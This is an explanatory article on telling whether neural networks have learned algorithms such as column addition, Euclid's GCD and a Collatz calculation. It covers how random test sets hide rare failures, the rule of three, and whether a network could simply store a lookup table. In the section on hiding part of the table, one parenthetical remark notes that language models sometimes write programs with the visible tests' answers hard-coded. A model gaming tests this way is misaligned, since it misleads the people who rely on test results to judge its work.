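# How to judge whether a neural network has learned an algorithm, and how impressive the result is

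## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite set of rules that gives the right answer for every input of a task, whatever the input's size. One example is the column method for adding whole numbers. A person writes one number under the other and starts at the right-hand column. They add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, carry a 1 if the result is ten or more, and repeat this in the next column to the left. The same rules work for numbers with three digits or three thousand.

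A programmer can write the column method of addition directly into a computer. A neural network usually starts with no rules for addition, and training adjusts it until it answers a set of examples correctly. The network may learn a procedure that works for all numbers, or it may learn a shortcut that gives the right answer on most of the inputs anyone has tried but fails elsewhere. Both can get the same test score, so researchers need other ways to tell them apart.

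### Networks, training and test sets

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple fixed formula, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training changes. Their count can range from about a hundred in a network for a toy problem to billions in the language models behind chatbots.

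To train a network to add, a computer gives it an example such as 372 + 158, compares its output with the right answer, 530, and measures the error. The computer then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would shrink the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that helps. After many thousands of repetitions the errors become small, even though nobody has told the network about carrying.

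To check that the network does more than reproduce stored answers, researchers test it on a held-out test set of examples not used in training. They usually draw both sets from the same training distribution, the rule that fixes how long the numbers are and how often each kind appears. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) further trained several language models on 50,000 addition problems each. They then tested the models on 2,000 problems for each range of lengths and measured exact-match accuracy, the share of problems whose whole answer was right. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, is a transformer with about a billion parameters. (Transformers, the design behind current language models, compare all positions of their input through a mechanism called attention.) After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, it answered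 94.44% of the test problems in that range correctly. About 10³⁰ pairs of such numbers exist, so stored answers can account for very little of the score. The model had learned something general about addition, but how general remains an open question.

### Function, algorithm and behaviour

A mathematical function specifies only which output belongs to each input. Addition, for example, pairs 372 and 158 with 530, and does the same for infinitely many other pairs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. A network's behaviour is the finite list of outputs it has given on the inputs people have tried.

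Very different algorithms can compute the same function. Sorting, for example, takes a list such as 5, 2, 4, 1 and returns 1, 2, 4, 5. Insertion sort builds the sorted list one item at a time: it starts with 5, puts 2 in front of it, inserts 4 between them, and puts 1 at the front. Merge sort splits the list into 5, 2 and 4, 1, sorts each half to get 2, 5 and 1, 4, and then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. The two methods give the same output on every list of numbers, but in the worst case for 1,000 items, insertion sort needs 499,500 comparisons and merge sort needs fewer than 9,000.

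A test score measures a network's behaviour on the inputs tested. Saying that the network adds is a claim about the function it computes, which covers even pairs of numbers that nobody will ever try. If we say it adds column by column, we are also making a claim about its algorithm. Correct sums cannot establish that claim, just as correctly sorted lists cannot show whether a program used insertion sort or merge sort.

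### Why finite data leave the rule open

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic form of this problem in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He defined an operation called quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she may always have meant quus, a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both rules. The same problem arises for any finite record of sums, because the record contains a largest number, and a rule can match addition up to that number and give 5 or any other answer above it. Infinitely many rules therefore fit the same record.

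Kripke considered and rejected several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) collects. A general instruction the person has learned, such as the column method, doesn't settle which rule she is following, because it consists of words and the sceptic can reinterpret "carry" too. Her disposition to answer with the sum doesn't settle it either. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can say that her rule departs from addition only at those numbers. The greater simplicity of addition is a reason to favour that hypothesis, but the sceptic wants the fact that makes one of the hypotheses true.

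Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. This version of the puzzle is easier. Kripke's sceptic doubts whether the person meant anything definite, whereas people who test a network have already said which function they want, and a network with fixed weights gives a definite output for each input if it does not choose its outputs at random. The remaining problem is one of evidence, because neither the training examples beforehand nor the test results afterwards are enough to establish which rule the network learns.

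The same Llama model illustrates this. Its accuracy fell from 94.44% to 0.10% on numbers of 16 and 17 digits, and it got nothing right on numbers of 18 and 19 digits. Occasional slips cannot explain such a drop. A model that used the column method and erred in one column out of 250 would score about 94% on 15-digit sums and still about 93% on 17-digit ones. Whatever the model had learned mostly gave correct sums up to the training length, but almost never beyond it. Barman and colleagues caution that longer sums test both whether a model can represent longer numbers and whether it can carry out the procedure, and that their measurements do not fully separate the two.

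Some learners give answers that depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as the position of a digit. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) prove that for any such learner and any training length, another learner responds identically to everything in training but differently to some longer input. Training therefore doesn't determine which rule such a learner follows. They also prove that finite experience can determine the rule for learners that never read such a quantity.

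Kripke's argument shows that data alone never determine the choice of addition over quus. Barman and colleagues go further and conclude that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use at all. That doesn't follow, because the choice can also depend on inductive bias, which is what a network's design and training make easy to learn before it sees any data. Children who have added only small numbers do go on to use addition, not quus, for larger ones.

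### Behaviour or inner parts?

People can agree on all of a network's outputs and still disagree about whether it implements a given algorithm. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) illustrates this with a small example. A network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double the sum. Since 2x + 2 equals 2(x + 1) for every x, testing more inputs cannot show which method the network uses.

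On one view, a network implements an algorithm if its outputs match the algorithm's on new inputs as well as old ones, however it computes them. Users depend on the outputs, and anyone can check them without access to the weights. But this definition makes very different algorithms interchangeable if they produce the same outputs, and it reduces an algorithm to a compact description of which outputs it gives.

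The rival view requires inner parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps. A network implements 2(x + 1) only if something inside it stands for x + 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise through interventions. Suppose someone reaches into the column method halfway through a sum and changes a carry from 0 to 1. The next digit of the answer goes up by one (a 9 becomes a 0 and produces a carry of its own). If a network implements the column method, some pattern of activity inside it should correspond to that carry, and forcing the pattern into its "carry 1" state should change the network's answer in the same way. In symbols, for every permitted intervention i on the network L:

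τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the intervention on H that matches i, and τ maps states of the network to states of the algorithm.

Networks rarely keep each variable of an algorithm in its own group of units, so the dictionary needs some freedom to combine and rearrange the units' activity. With unlimited freedom, however, the definition becomes too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that a suitable dictionary exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, provided the network is large enough and its layers lose hardly any information. The definition would then count every such network as implementing every algorithm for its task.

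Geiger and colleagues accept the result but reply that implementation in this thin sense explains little. A match is useful when it helps predict what the system will do with untried inputs, and a contrived dictionary does not help with this. They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match or differ in the same way as two faces do. If she uses a general comparison of "same" and "different", she should also be able to do this with a pair of arrows. If she fails, the original test did not measure the general ability.

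By 2024, Morrison wrote, researchers had found such parts only for a handful of tasks in a handful of networks. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, therefore try a third criterion, learning speed. They trained 100 small networks, identical in layout but with different starting weights, to compute 2x + 2. A network can do this by doubling and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling. The first algorithm needs one change to produce 4x + 2 but two to produce 4x + 4. The reverse is true of the second, because 4x + 4 equals 4(x + 1). They then retrained each network on six pairs of new functions and recorded which function in each pair it learned faster. They credited a network with an algorithm if at least five pairs pointed to it.

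Thirteen networks were classified as computing 2x + 2 and 54 as computing 2(x + 1), whereas coin flips would have classified about 22 in total. Accuracy was unrelated to the classification, both inside the training range and far outside it. Looking for the intermediate values did not distinguish the two algorithms either, because a simple readout recovered both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer. This is expected, since 2x only rescales the input and x + 1 only shifts it.

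These results show a real difference between networks that compute the same function, but it is less clear that the networks use different algorithms. When Morrison and colleagues changed only the learning rule for a tiny hand-built network that plainly doubles its input and then adds 2, the result switched to 2(x + 1), which means adding 1 before doubling. Learning speed may therefore reflect the training method as much as the network's calculation.

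If someone only wants to know whether a network will add correctly, the behavioural view is right that the outputs are what count, since 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) always give the same answer. But nobody can test every input, so the network's internals are useful as evidence about what it will do on the untested ones.

### How impressive is the result?

If a network adds correctly, how impressive the result is depends on four separate questions, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

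No number of correct sums can prove that a network adds correctly on all inputs, though one wrong sum disproves it. The pattern of errors is still informative. If a network used a sound procedure with occasional slips, its accuracy should decline gradually as sums get longer, but the Llama model's accuracy dropped abruptly.

A network may follow a rule that training found or one that its designers supplied. Barman and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers of up to 20 digits. It scored zero on 23- and 24-digit numbers, but 34.20% when they added labels marking which column each digit belongs to. The labels contain no rule for carrying, yet Barman and colleagues attribute most of this result to them. He and Wu supplied even more of their system, which reversed a string of a million symbols after training on strings of at most five. They built its memory from their theory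 and enlarged it after training. The system learned only the controller that operates the memory.

How impressive a result is depends partly on how hard the task is for known methods. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length that fits in memory, so a network that adds does nothing new. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring large whole numbers on an ordinary computer, so a network that did it would be remarkable however it worked. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose measuring difficulty by drawing a calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and size is the number of connections. The same function can have different circuits: (x + 1)(x + 1) has depth 2 and size 6, while x² + 2x + 1 has depth 3 and size 8. The measure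 therefore describes an algorithm, and a task's difficulty has to be judged by the best known algorithm for it. Adding two numbers has depth 1 and size 2, which is about as simple as a circuit gets. But the measure treats each number as a single item, so it rates 3-digit and 300-digit sums as equally difficult, even though the models above failed on longer numbers.

Training the model took a lot of data and computation. Llama-3.2-1B went through the 50,000 training problems ten times, on top of all the text from its original training, and still failed at 16 digits. Running the model also takes a lot of computation. A network of this kind performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text it produces, or about two billion here, while the column method needs 15 short steps for a 15-digit sum.

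Some of the tests below compare the network with a baseline, a simpler method whose score shows how much of the result needs explaining. One baseline is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their answers.

| Question | Tests that address it |
|---|---|
| Is the answer right on all inputs? | Exact-match accuracy on inputs unlike those in training, especially longer ones; proofs about what a finite test can establish; inspection of the weights |
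| Did training find the rule, or did the designers supply it? | Retraining without the designers' aids; comparison with weights that a person or a compiler has calculated |
| How hard is the task for known methods? | Comparison with a hand-written program |
| What did the result cost in data and computation? | Counts of training examples, parameters and operations, next to the size of a lookup table and the running cost of a program |

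## What a high score on random test inputs can hide

A test score is an average over the test set, so common kinds of input count more than rare ones. If one kind makes up a share s of the test and the network gets a fraction a of it right, that kind adds s × a to the score. A network that fails on every input of a kind making up 0.1% of the test therefore loses only a tenth of a percentage point. When researchers draw test inputs at random, some kinds can be much more common than others even though nobody chose the shares.

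### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it for every pair by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then repeating this with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 160 and 120, the first remainder is 40, which divides 120 exactly, so the GCD is 40.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find GCDs from examples alone. He drew both numbers uniformly at random between 1 and a million and wrote them as digits in a chosen base. In base 30, for example, 120 is written as a 4 followed by a 0. There are 10¹² possible pairs, so hardly any test pair can have appeared in training.

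Charton tested each network on two sets of 100,000 pairs. He drew the natural test set the same way as the training pairs. For the stratified set, he built about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100.

The two sets differ a great deal, because small GCDs are much more common than large ones. A random number is divisible by k with probability 1/k, so both numbers are divisible by k with probability 1/k². After division by k, they must have no further factor in common, which has probability 6/π², or about 0.608. The share of pairs with GCD k is therefore:

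P(GCD = k) = 6 / (π²k²)

About 60.8% of random pairs have GCD 1, 15.2% have GCD 2 and 6.8% have GCD 3. Only about 24 of the 100,000 natural test pairs have GCD 50. A program that always answers 1 would score about 61%. Charton's networks for bases 211 and 997 scored 61.3%, and 1 was the only GCD they got right.

The base-10 network scored 84.7%, which looks much better, but it got only 13 of the first 100 GCDs right. The base-30 network scored 94.7% with 27. Charton found that three rules describe nearly all the answers these networks gave:

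1. The network gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of the primes that divide the base. In base 10 they are the products of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and one from 1, 5, 25.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number on this list that divides the GCD.

In base 10, the network therefore outputs 10 for pairs with GCD 30, 5 for pairs with GCD 15, and 1 for pairs with GCD 7. The list contains the divisors that are easy to read off the last digits. In base 2, for instance, a number is divisible by 4 if it ends in two zeros. The numbers 8 and 12 are written 1000 and 1100, so counting their shared final zeros gives the right answer, 4. The numbers 7 and 14 are written 111 and 1110, which share no final zeros, so the network outputs 1 instead of 7.

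These rules are enough to work out the base-10 score without running the network. It is 0.608 times the sum of 1/k² over the list, and since every number on the list is a product, the sum splits into two brackets:

0.608 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625) ≈ 0.843

This is close to the measured 84.7%. The same calculation for base 30 gives 94.6%, against a measured 94.7%. (Charton's appendix gives a theoretical score of 88.6% for base 10, but its formula for combining two primes doesn't agree with the direct sum. For base 15 the formula gives 80.3% and the direct sum 71.2%, while the network scored 71.7%.)

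A larger network did not help. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size scored about 61%.

### More GCDs, lower score

The choice of training examples mattered much more than the size of the network. With uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers in training were above 100,000, so training almost never included an easy pair such as 6 and 9. Charton switched to log-uniform sampling, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, and left the test sets unchanged. The base-10 network went from 13 correct GCDs to 48, and the best network, in base 2401, reached 73.

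He then also made large GCDs more common in training, with frequencies proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The best networks now got 91 of the first 100 GCDs right. The nine they missed were the primes from 59 to 97, which are the GCDs of about 0.1% of random pairs.

| Network | Score on random pairs | Correct GCDs up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 (calculated) | 60.8% | 1 |
| Base 211, uniform training | 61.3% | 1 |
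| Base 10, uniform training | 84.7% | 13 |
| Base 30, uniform training | 94.7% | 27 |
| Base 420, uniform training | 96.8% | 38 |
| Base 1000, log-uniform numbers | 99.1% | 71 |
| Base 1000, log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 97.9% | 91 |

In base 1000, the last change let the network predict 20 more GCDs correctly but lowered its score on random pairs from 99.1% to 97.9%. Anyone choosing between the two networks by that score would have kept the one that predicted fewer GCDs correctly.

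When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, a network's score on random pairs could fall sharply while the number of GCDs it got right stayed the same. One base-10 network scored 81% on random pairs and got 14 GCDs right. After another 300,000 examples, it still got 14 right but scored only 6%. It still sorted the pairs into the same groups, by the divisors it could read off the last digits. But because the GCDs were equally common, training no longer favoured any one answer within a group. For the group that contains GCD 1, the network's answer had changed from 1 to a near-even split between 11 and 19. That change alone made it wrong on the 61% of random pairs whose GCD is 1.

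Stratified scores can also mislead. A base-1000 network trained in this way eventually got 95 of the 100 GCDs right by Charton's count, but it was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Most random pairs have one of these three GCDs, so the network would get at most about 60% of random pairs right, no better than always answering 1.

Charton describes what the networks learn as a sieve, unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, that adds one prime after another to the list. He expects training to add every GCD eventually. But there are infinitely many primes, so the list will always be missing some, whereas Euclid's algorithm works without a list. So none of these networks had learned an algorithm for the GCD.

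### A low score with structure behind it

A low score can be misleading in the opposite way. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a calculation from the Collatz sequence, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The calculation starts with an odd number n and has two loops:

- While the number is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2. Call the number of repetitions k.
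- While the number is even, halve it. Call the number of repetitions k′.

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, so k = 3. The second loop halves 26 once, so k′ = 1 and the answer is 13. If both loop lengths are known, a single formula gives the answer:

answer = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to 10¹². The scores ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32.

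The base-3 network scored far lower than the base-24 network, but Charton and Narayanan found that every network learned the same classes of input in the same order. Each class consists of the numbers with a particular pair of loop lengths, and a network got either more than 95% of a class right or less than 1%. A network's score therefore depends on which classes it has learned and how common they are. Since a pair (k, k′) occurs with probability 1/2^(k+k′), classes with long loops are rare, and a network can score high on random inputs without having learned them.

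| Loop lengths (k, k′) learned | Share of odd numbers | Measured score | Examples of bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| Also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 37% | 11 |
| Also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% | 55–56% | 5, 13, 19 |
| Also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 70–71% | 7, 21, 27 |

The loop lengths depend on the last digits of the number in base 2; for example, the length k is the number of 1s at the end. This helps explain why bases 16 and 32 worked well, because each of their digits stands for a fixed group of base-2 digits. How the networks for odd bases found the same classes is still unexplained.

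The errors also had a pattern. The right answer is always odd, but a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even, far more than expected if a network that scored 71% had been guessing when it was wrong. Most of these even answers were exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the right one, because the network had stopped the second loop too early. For example, the first loop turns 53 into 80, and halving 80 four times gives the right answer, 5. The base-27 network had learned to halve at most three times when k = 1, as it is here, so by this pattern it would answer 10. Across the networks, Charton and Narayanan attribute over 90% of failures to correct arithmetic with the wrong loop lengths.

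"Correct arithmetic" is a slight overstatement for some bases. In base 26, only 328 of 10,675 errors were exactly the right answer times a power of two, while about 6,000 were within 0.1% of such a multiple. In the near misses, the network used the wrong loop length and also got some digits wrong, but its answers were still far from random.

Equal scores can also have different causes. Charton and Narayanan trained a second group of networks to output only the two loop lengths, without doing the arithmetic. In odd bases these networks scored 25%, because they output k = 1, k′ = 1 for every input. The base-3 network in the main experiment also scored 25%, but it did the arithmetic, on numbers up to a trillion, and got it right whenever both loop lengths were 1.

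The best networks also failed consistently on one kind of input. The base-24 network made only 243 errors in 100,000 tests, but it never gave a right answer when k was 11 or more. Only one odd number in 1,024 has a k that large, so these failures barely lower the score. Charton and Narayanan therefore conclude that none of the networks learned a general algorithm. They add that ordinary programs have limits too, such as a maximum size for whole numbers. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program given more memory can use the same loop on larger numbers, whereas these networks had to learn each new loop length from examples.

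Changing the mix of training examples had worked well for the GCD, but it did not help here. When Charton and Narayanan made all values of k equally common in training, scores in odd bases fell to around zero and most scores in even bases fell slightly. On a third task, calculating remainders of large powers, *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) reports that sampling small numbers more often raised accuracy above 80%. Researchers therefore have to find a better mix for each task by trial.

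### Carries that random sums almost never contain

Addition has rare inputs of its own, and their frequency is easy to calculate. Two random digits can form 100 pairs:

- 45 pairs add up to 10 or more, so the column produces a carry.
- 10 pairs add up to exactly 9, so the column passes on a carry if one arrives from the right.
- 45 pairs add up to 8 or less, so the column stops any carry that arrives.

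A carry starts in the last column of a ten-digit sum and runs through the other nine only if the digits in the last column add up to 10 or more and the digits in every other column add up to 9. The probability of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. One example is 1,234,567,895 + 8,765,432,105 = 10,000,000,000. A test of 10,000 random sums has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of including even one such case.

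A network can take advantage of this. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, describe a shortcut that works out each digit of the answer from only a few columns to its right. Suppose the shortcut assumes that no carry arrives if those columns all add up to 9. It then fails only when a carry has come from further away. The probabilities above give its error rate on random ten-digit sums:

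| Columns the shortcut looks at | Share of sums wrong | Expected errors in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 3 | 0.32% | 32 |
| 4 | 0.027% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.2 |

With three columns, the shortcut scores 99.7%. With five, it has about an 80% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random sums, even though it gets every full-length carry wrong.

Kim and No tested for this failure in masked diffusion models that add 32-digit numbers. These models start with the answer hidden and can fill in its digits in any order, though they usually fill in the most confidently predicted digit first. Kim and No trained the same small transformer on 20,000 sums in three ways. The standard method hides digits at random. PUMA trains on partly completed answers in which the most confidently predicted digits are filled in first, and PAPL gives more weight to digits that are already easy for the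 network.

Each network was tested on 10,000 ordinary sums and on sets of 500 sums with long chains. A chain is a run of neighbouring columns whose digits add up to 9 in each column, so the answer's digit just to the left of the chain depends on whether a carry enters the chain from the right.

| Training method | Ordinary sums | Chains of 12 or more | Chains of 20 or more | Chains of 28 or more |
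|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 86.4% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 61.8% | 46.2% | 2.6% |

The three networks look equally good on ordinary sums, but on the longest chains one is almost always right and another is almost always wrong.

Kim and No then made the networks fill in the answer from the last digit to the first, as a person does with the column method. The PUMA network now got every test sum right, so its weights were good enough and its earlier errors came from the order in which it filled in the digits. The PAPL network still scored only 3.0% on the longest chains. LLaDA-8B, a much larger language model of the same type with eight billion parameters, also had trouble with the order. It failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with chains of 28 when it chose its own order, and on none when it started from the last digit.

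### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a network makes no errors on n inputs drawn independently at random. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This chance is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that the drug never causes the effect.

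If a network gets all 10,000 random sums in a test right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.03%, but only on sums drawn the same way as the test. Suppose a network gets ten-digit sums wrong only when a carry runs from the last digit through to the first. Its error rate on random ten-digit sums would be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than 1/600,000 of that bound. A tester would need about 6.7 billion random sums to have a 95% chance of including even one such carry.

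Building the rare cases on purpose takes much less testing than waiting for them to appear at random. Kim and No could make 500 sums with long chains of carries by choosing pairs of digits that add up to 9. Their standard network got all 500 right in each group when it started from the last digit, so by the rule of three, its error rate within each group is at most about 0.6%. That bound is looser than 0.03%, but it covers the inputs on which a shortcut would fail.

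### Building a test that finds rare failures

**Stratified test sets.** A tester can divide the inputs into groups, draw enough from each, and report a score for each group. The hard part is choosing what to group by. Charton used the answer itself, Kim and No used the length of the chain, and in the Collatz task the loop lengths turned out to matter. If the tester picks the wrong feature, rare failures stay hidden inside the groups. For example, grouping sums by their number of digits would leave long chains just as rare within each group. The overall score on random inputs is still worth reporting because it measures how often a user with random inputs would get a wrong answer, as the base-1000 network with 95 correct GCDs illustrates.

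Knowledge of the task often suggests deliberately hard inputs on which a shortcut would fail. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes five sets of 100 three-digit sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. One set has no carries, and in another a carry from the last column runs through the middle column into the first. The language models tested, Mistral and Gemma, mostly got the first digit right when the middle column alone determined whether there was a carry into the first, but were often wrong when that also depended on the last column. The Neural GPU, an early network for arithmetic on long binary numbers, also failed on specially structured inputs.

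Hard cases need a separate score. Papailiopoulos, who runs a contest for the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, tests entries on 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases that include the longest carries. If all of these counted towards a single score, failing every edge case would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. Hard cases can also be used in training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a training set for a multiplication network that deliberately includes many sums with many carries, because random sampling hardly produces any. Testing whether a network trained on such cases has learned a general rule requires other hard cases.

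**Trivial baselines.** A network's score should be compared with the scores of very simple rules. The simplest rule, always giving the most common answer, scores 61% for the GCD and 25% for the Collatz loop lengths. A better rule for the GCD in base 10 is to answer with the largest product of 2s and 5s that divides both numbers. It scores 84.4%, so the base-10 network's 84.7% is no evidence that it learned anything more than this rule.

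**Error analysis.** Two networks with the same score can fail for different reasons, and their wrong answers often show why. Kim and No found 751 cases where the PUMA network filled in the digit above a chain before any digit of the chain itself. In all of them, the network had guessed the incoming carry from that column's own two digits. The answer was right in the 441 cases where the guess happened to be right, and wrong in the other 310.

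Patterns in the errors also need to be compared with the correct answers. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that in tests on 20-digit sums, almost all failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But about 98% of uniformly random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row, so the pattern suggests a weakness with carries only if the network fails less often on sums without it.

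Some errors do look like occasional slips. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that language models' mistakes on long sums often fit a statistical model with one parameter, the fixed probability of an error at each difficult carry. These carries occur in about one column in five, and the statistical model assumes that the language model gets every other digit right. A network that errs this way may get the same sort of carry right in one sum and wrong in the next. By contrast, the base-27 Collatz network stopped its second loop too early on 99% of the inputs that needed more halvings than it had learned.

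## Could a lookup table do it?

A network could get every test sum right without calculating anything if it had stored the answer to every sum. The size of such a lookup table is easy to work out. If the full table is far larger than the network can hold, the network must be doing something else.

### Counting the bits

The counting test has three steps:

1. Count the possible inputs, N.
2. Multiply N by the number of bits one answer takes. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so an answer with V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits.
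3. Compare the result with what the network can store, which is its number of parameters, P, times the number of bits stored per parameter, c.

A full table can fit only if:

N × log₂ V ≤ c × P

The inputs themselves need no space, because a table can list its answers in a fixed order and find each one by its position.

The hardest quantity to measure is c. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contain no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Morris and colleagues calculated how much the network's predictions reduce the number of bits needed to write out the data. That reduction is the amount the network has stored. As they made the dataset larger, this amount rose and then levelled off at the network's capacity.

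The estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across 16 networks with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 bits with 32-bit weights. Individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits.

Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, from networks trained on made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to memorise random answers. All of these figures describe how much training stores. The weights could in principle hold more, up to the memory they occupy, which is usually 16 or 32 bits each. A verdict from the counting test is therefore safe only if it holds across this whole range.

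A lookup table for adding two 10-digit numbers is far too large for these models to store. It needs an entry for each of the 10²⁰ possible pairs, and each entry takes 34.2 bits because the sum has about 2 × 10¹⁰ possible values. The full table needs about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, or nearly 10²¹ parameters at 3.6 bits each. The billion-parameter Llama model from the first section could store about 100 million of these sums, or one in a trillion. At 32 bits per parameter, it could store about one in 100 billion. One trained adder has only 62 parameters, which could store 58 sums at 32 bits per parameter.

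By contrast, a network that is small by current standards could store the full table for addition modulo 97. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and each takes 6.6 bits because there are 97 possible answers, so the whole table needs about 62,000 bits. Storing it would take about 17,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 79,000 at Song and Ye's 0.785.

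| Task | Possible inputs | Bits for a full table | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 9,409 | 62,000 | 17,000 |
| Adding 2-digit numbers | 10,000 | 76,000 | 21,000 |
| Adding 3-digit numbers | 1 million | 11 million | 3 million |
| Adding 4-digit numbers | 100 million | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Adding 5-digit numbers | 10 billion | 180 billion | 49 billion |
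| Adding 10-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |

By this estimate, a network with a billion parameters could store all sums of 4-digit numbers, but not all sums of 5-digit numbers, even at 32 bits per parameter. A perfect score on 3-digit sums therefore doesn't rule out that a language model of that size is using a lookup table.

Training data also limits what a lookup table could contain, because a network can't store answers it was never trained on. This was the argument in the first section about the Llama model's 15-digit sums. It doesn't require an estimate of c, but it does require a record of the training data, which outsiders rarely have for large language models.

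### Hiding part of the table

If the full table would fit, a tester can hide some of its cells during training and test the network on those. Stored answers are no help with a hidden cell, so a network that had only memorised would have to guess, and would get about 1% of the hidden cells right in arithmetic modulo 97. (Hidden tests also catch language models that write programs with the answers to the visible tests hard-coded.)

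Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, did this with small transformers and a range of operations. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the input contained no digits and the network had to learn everything about a number from the cells in which it appeared. Their best-known experiment used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

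The network trained on half of the cells. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the hidden cells stayed near chance until about step 100,000, then climbed, and was nearly perfect after close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store more than 20 copies of the full table. It could therefore have memorized every training cell without learning anything more, and for most of the run it appeared to have done so.

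A low score on hidden cells may therefore only mean that training stopped too early, especially if data are scarce. In another of Power and colleagues' tasks, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25–30% of the cells, removing a further 1% of the data raised the typical time to 99% accuracy on the hidden cells by 40–50%. The delay also depends on the training method. The million-step run did not use weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. With weight decay, networks could generalise from less than half the data they needed with most of the other methods tried.

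For some operations, the networks only memorised the cells they trained on. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they did not learn to predict the hidden cells within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table. This table has the same 9,409 cells as the one for addition, so the counting test cannot distinguish the two cases.

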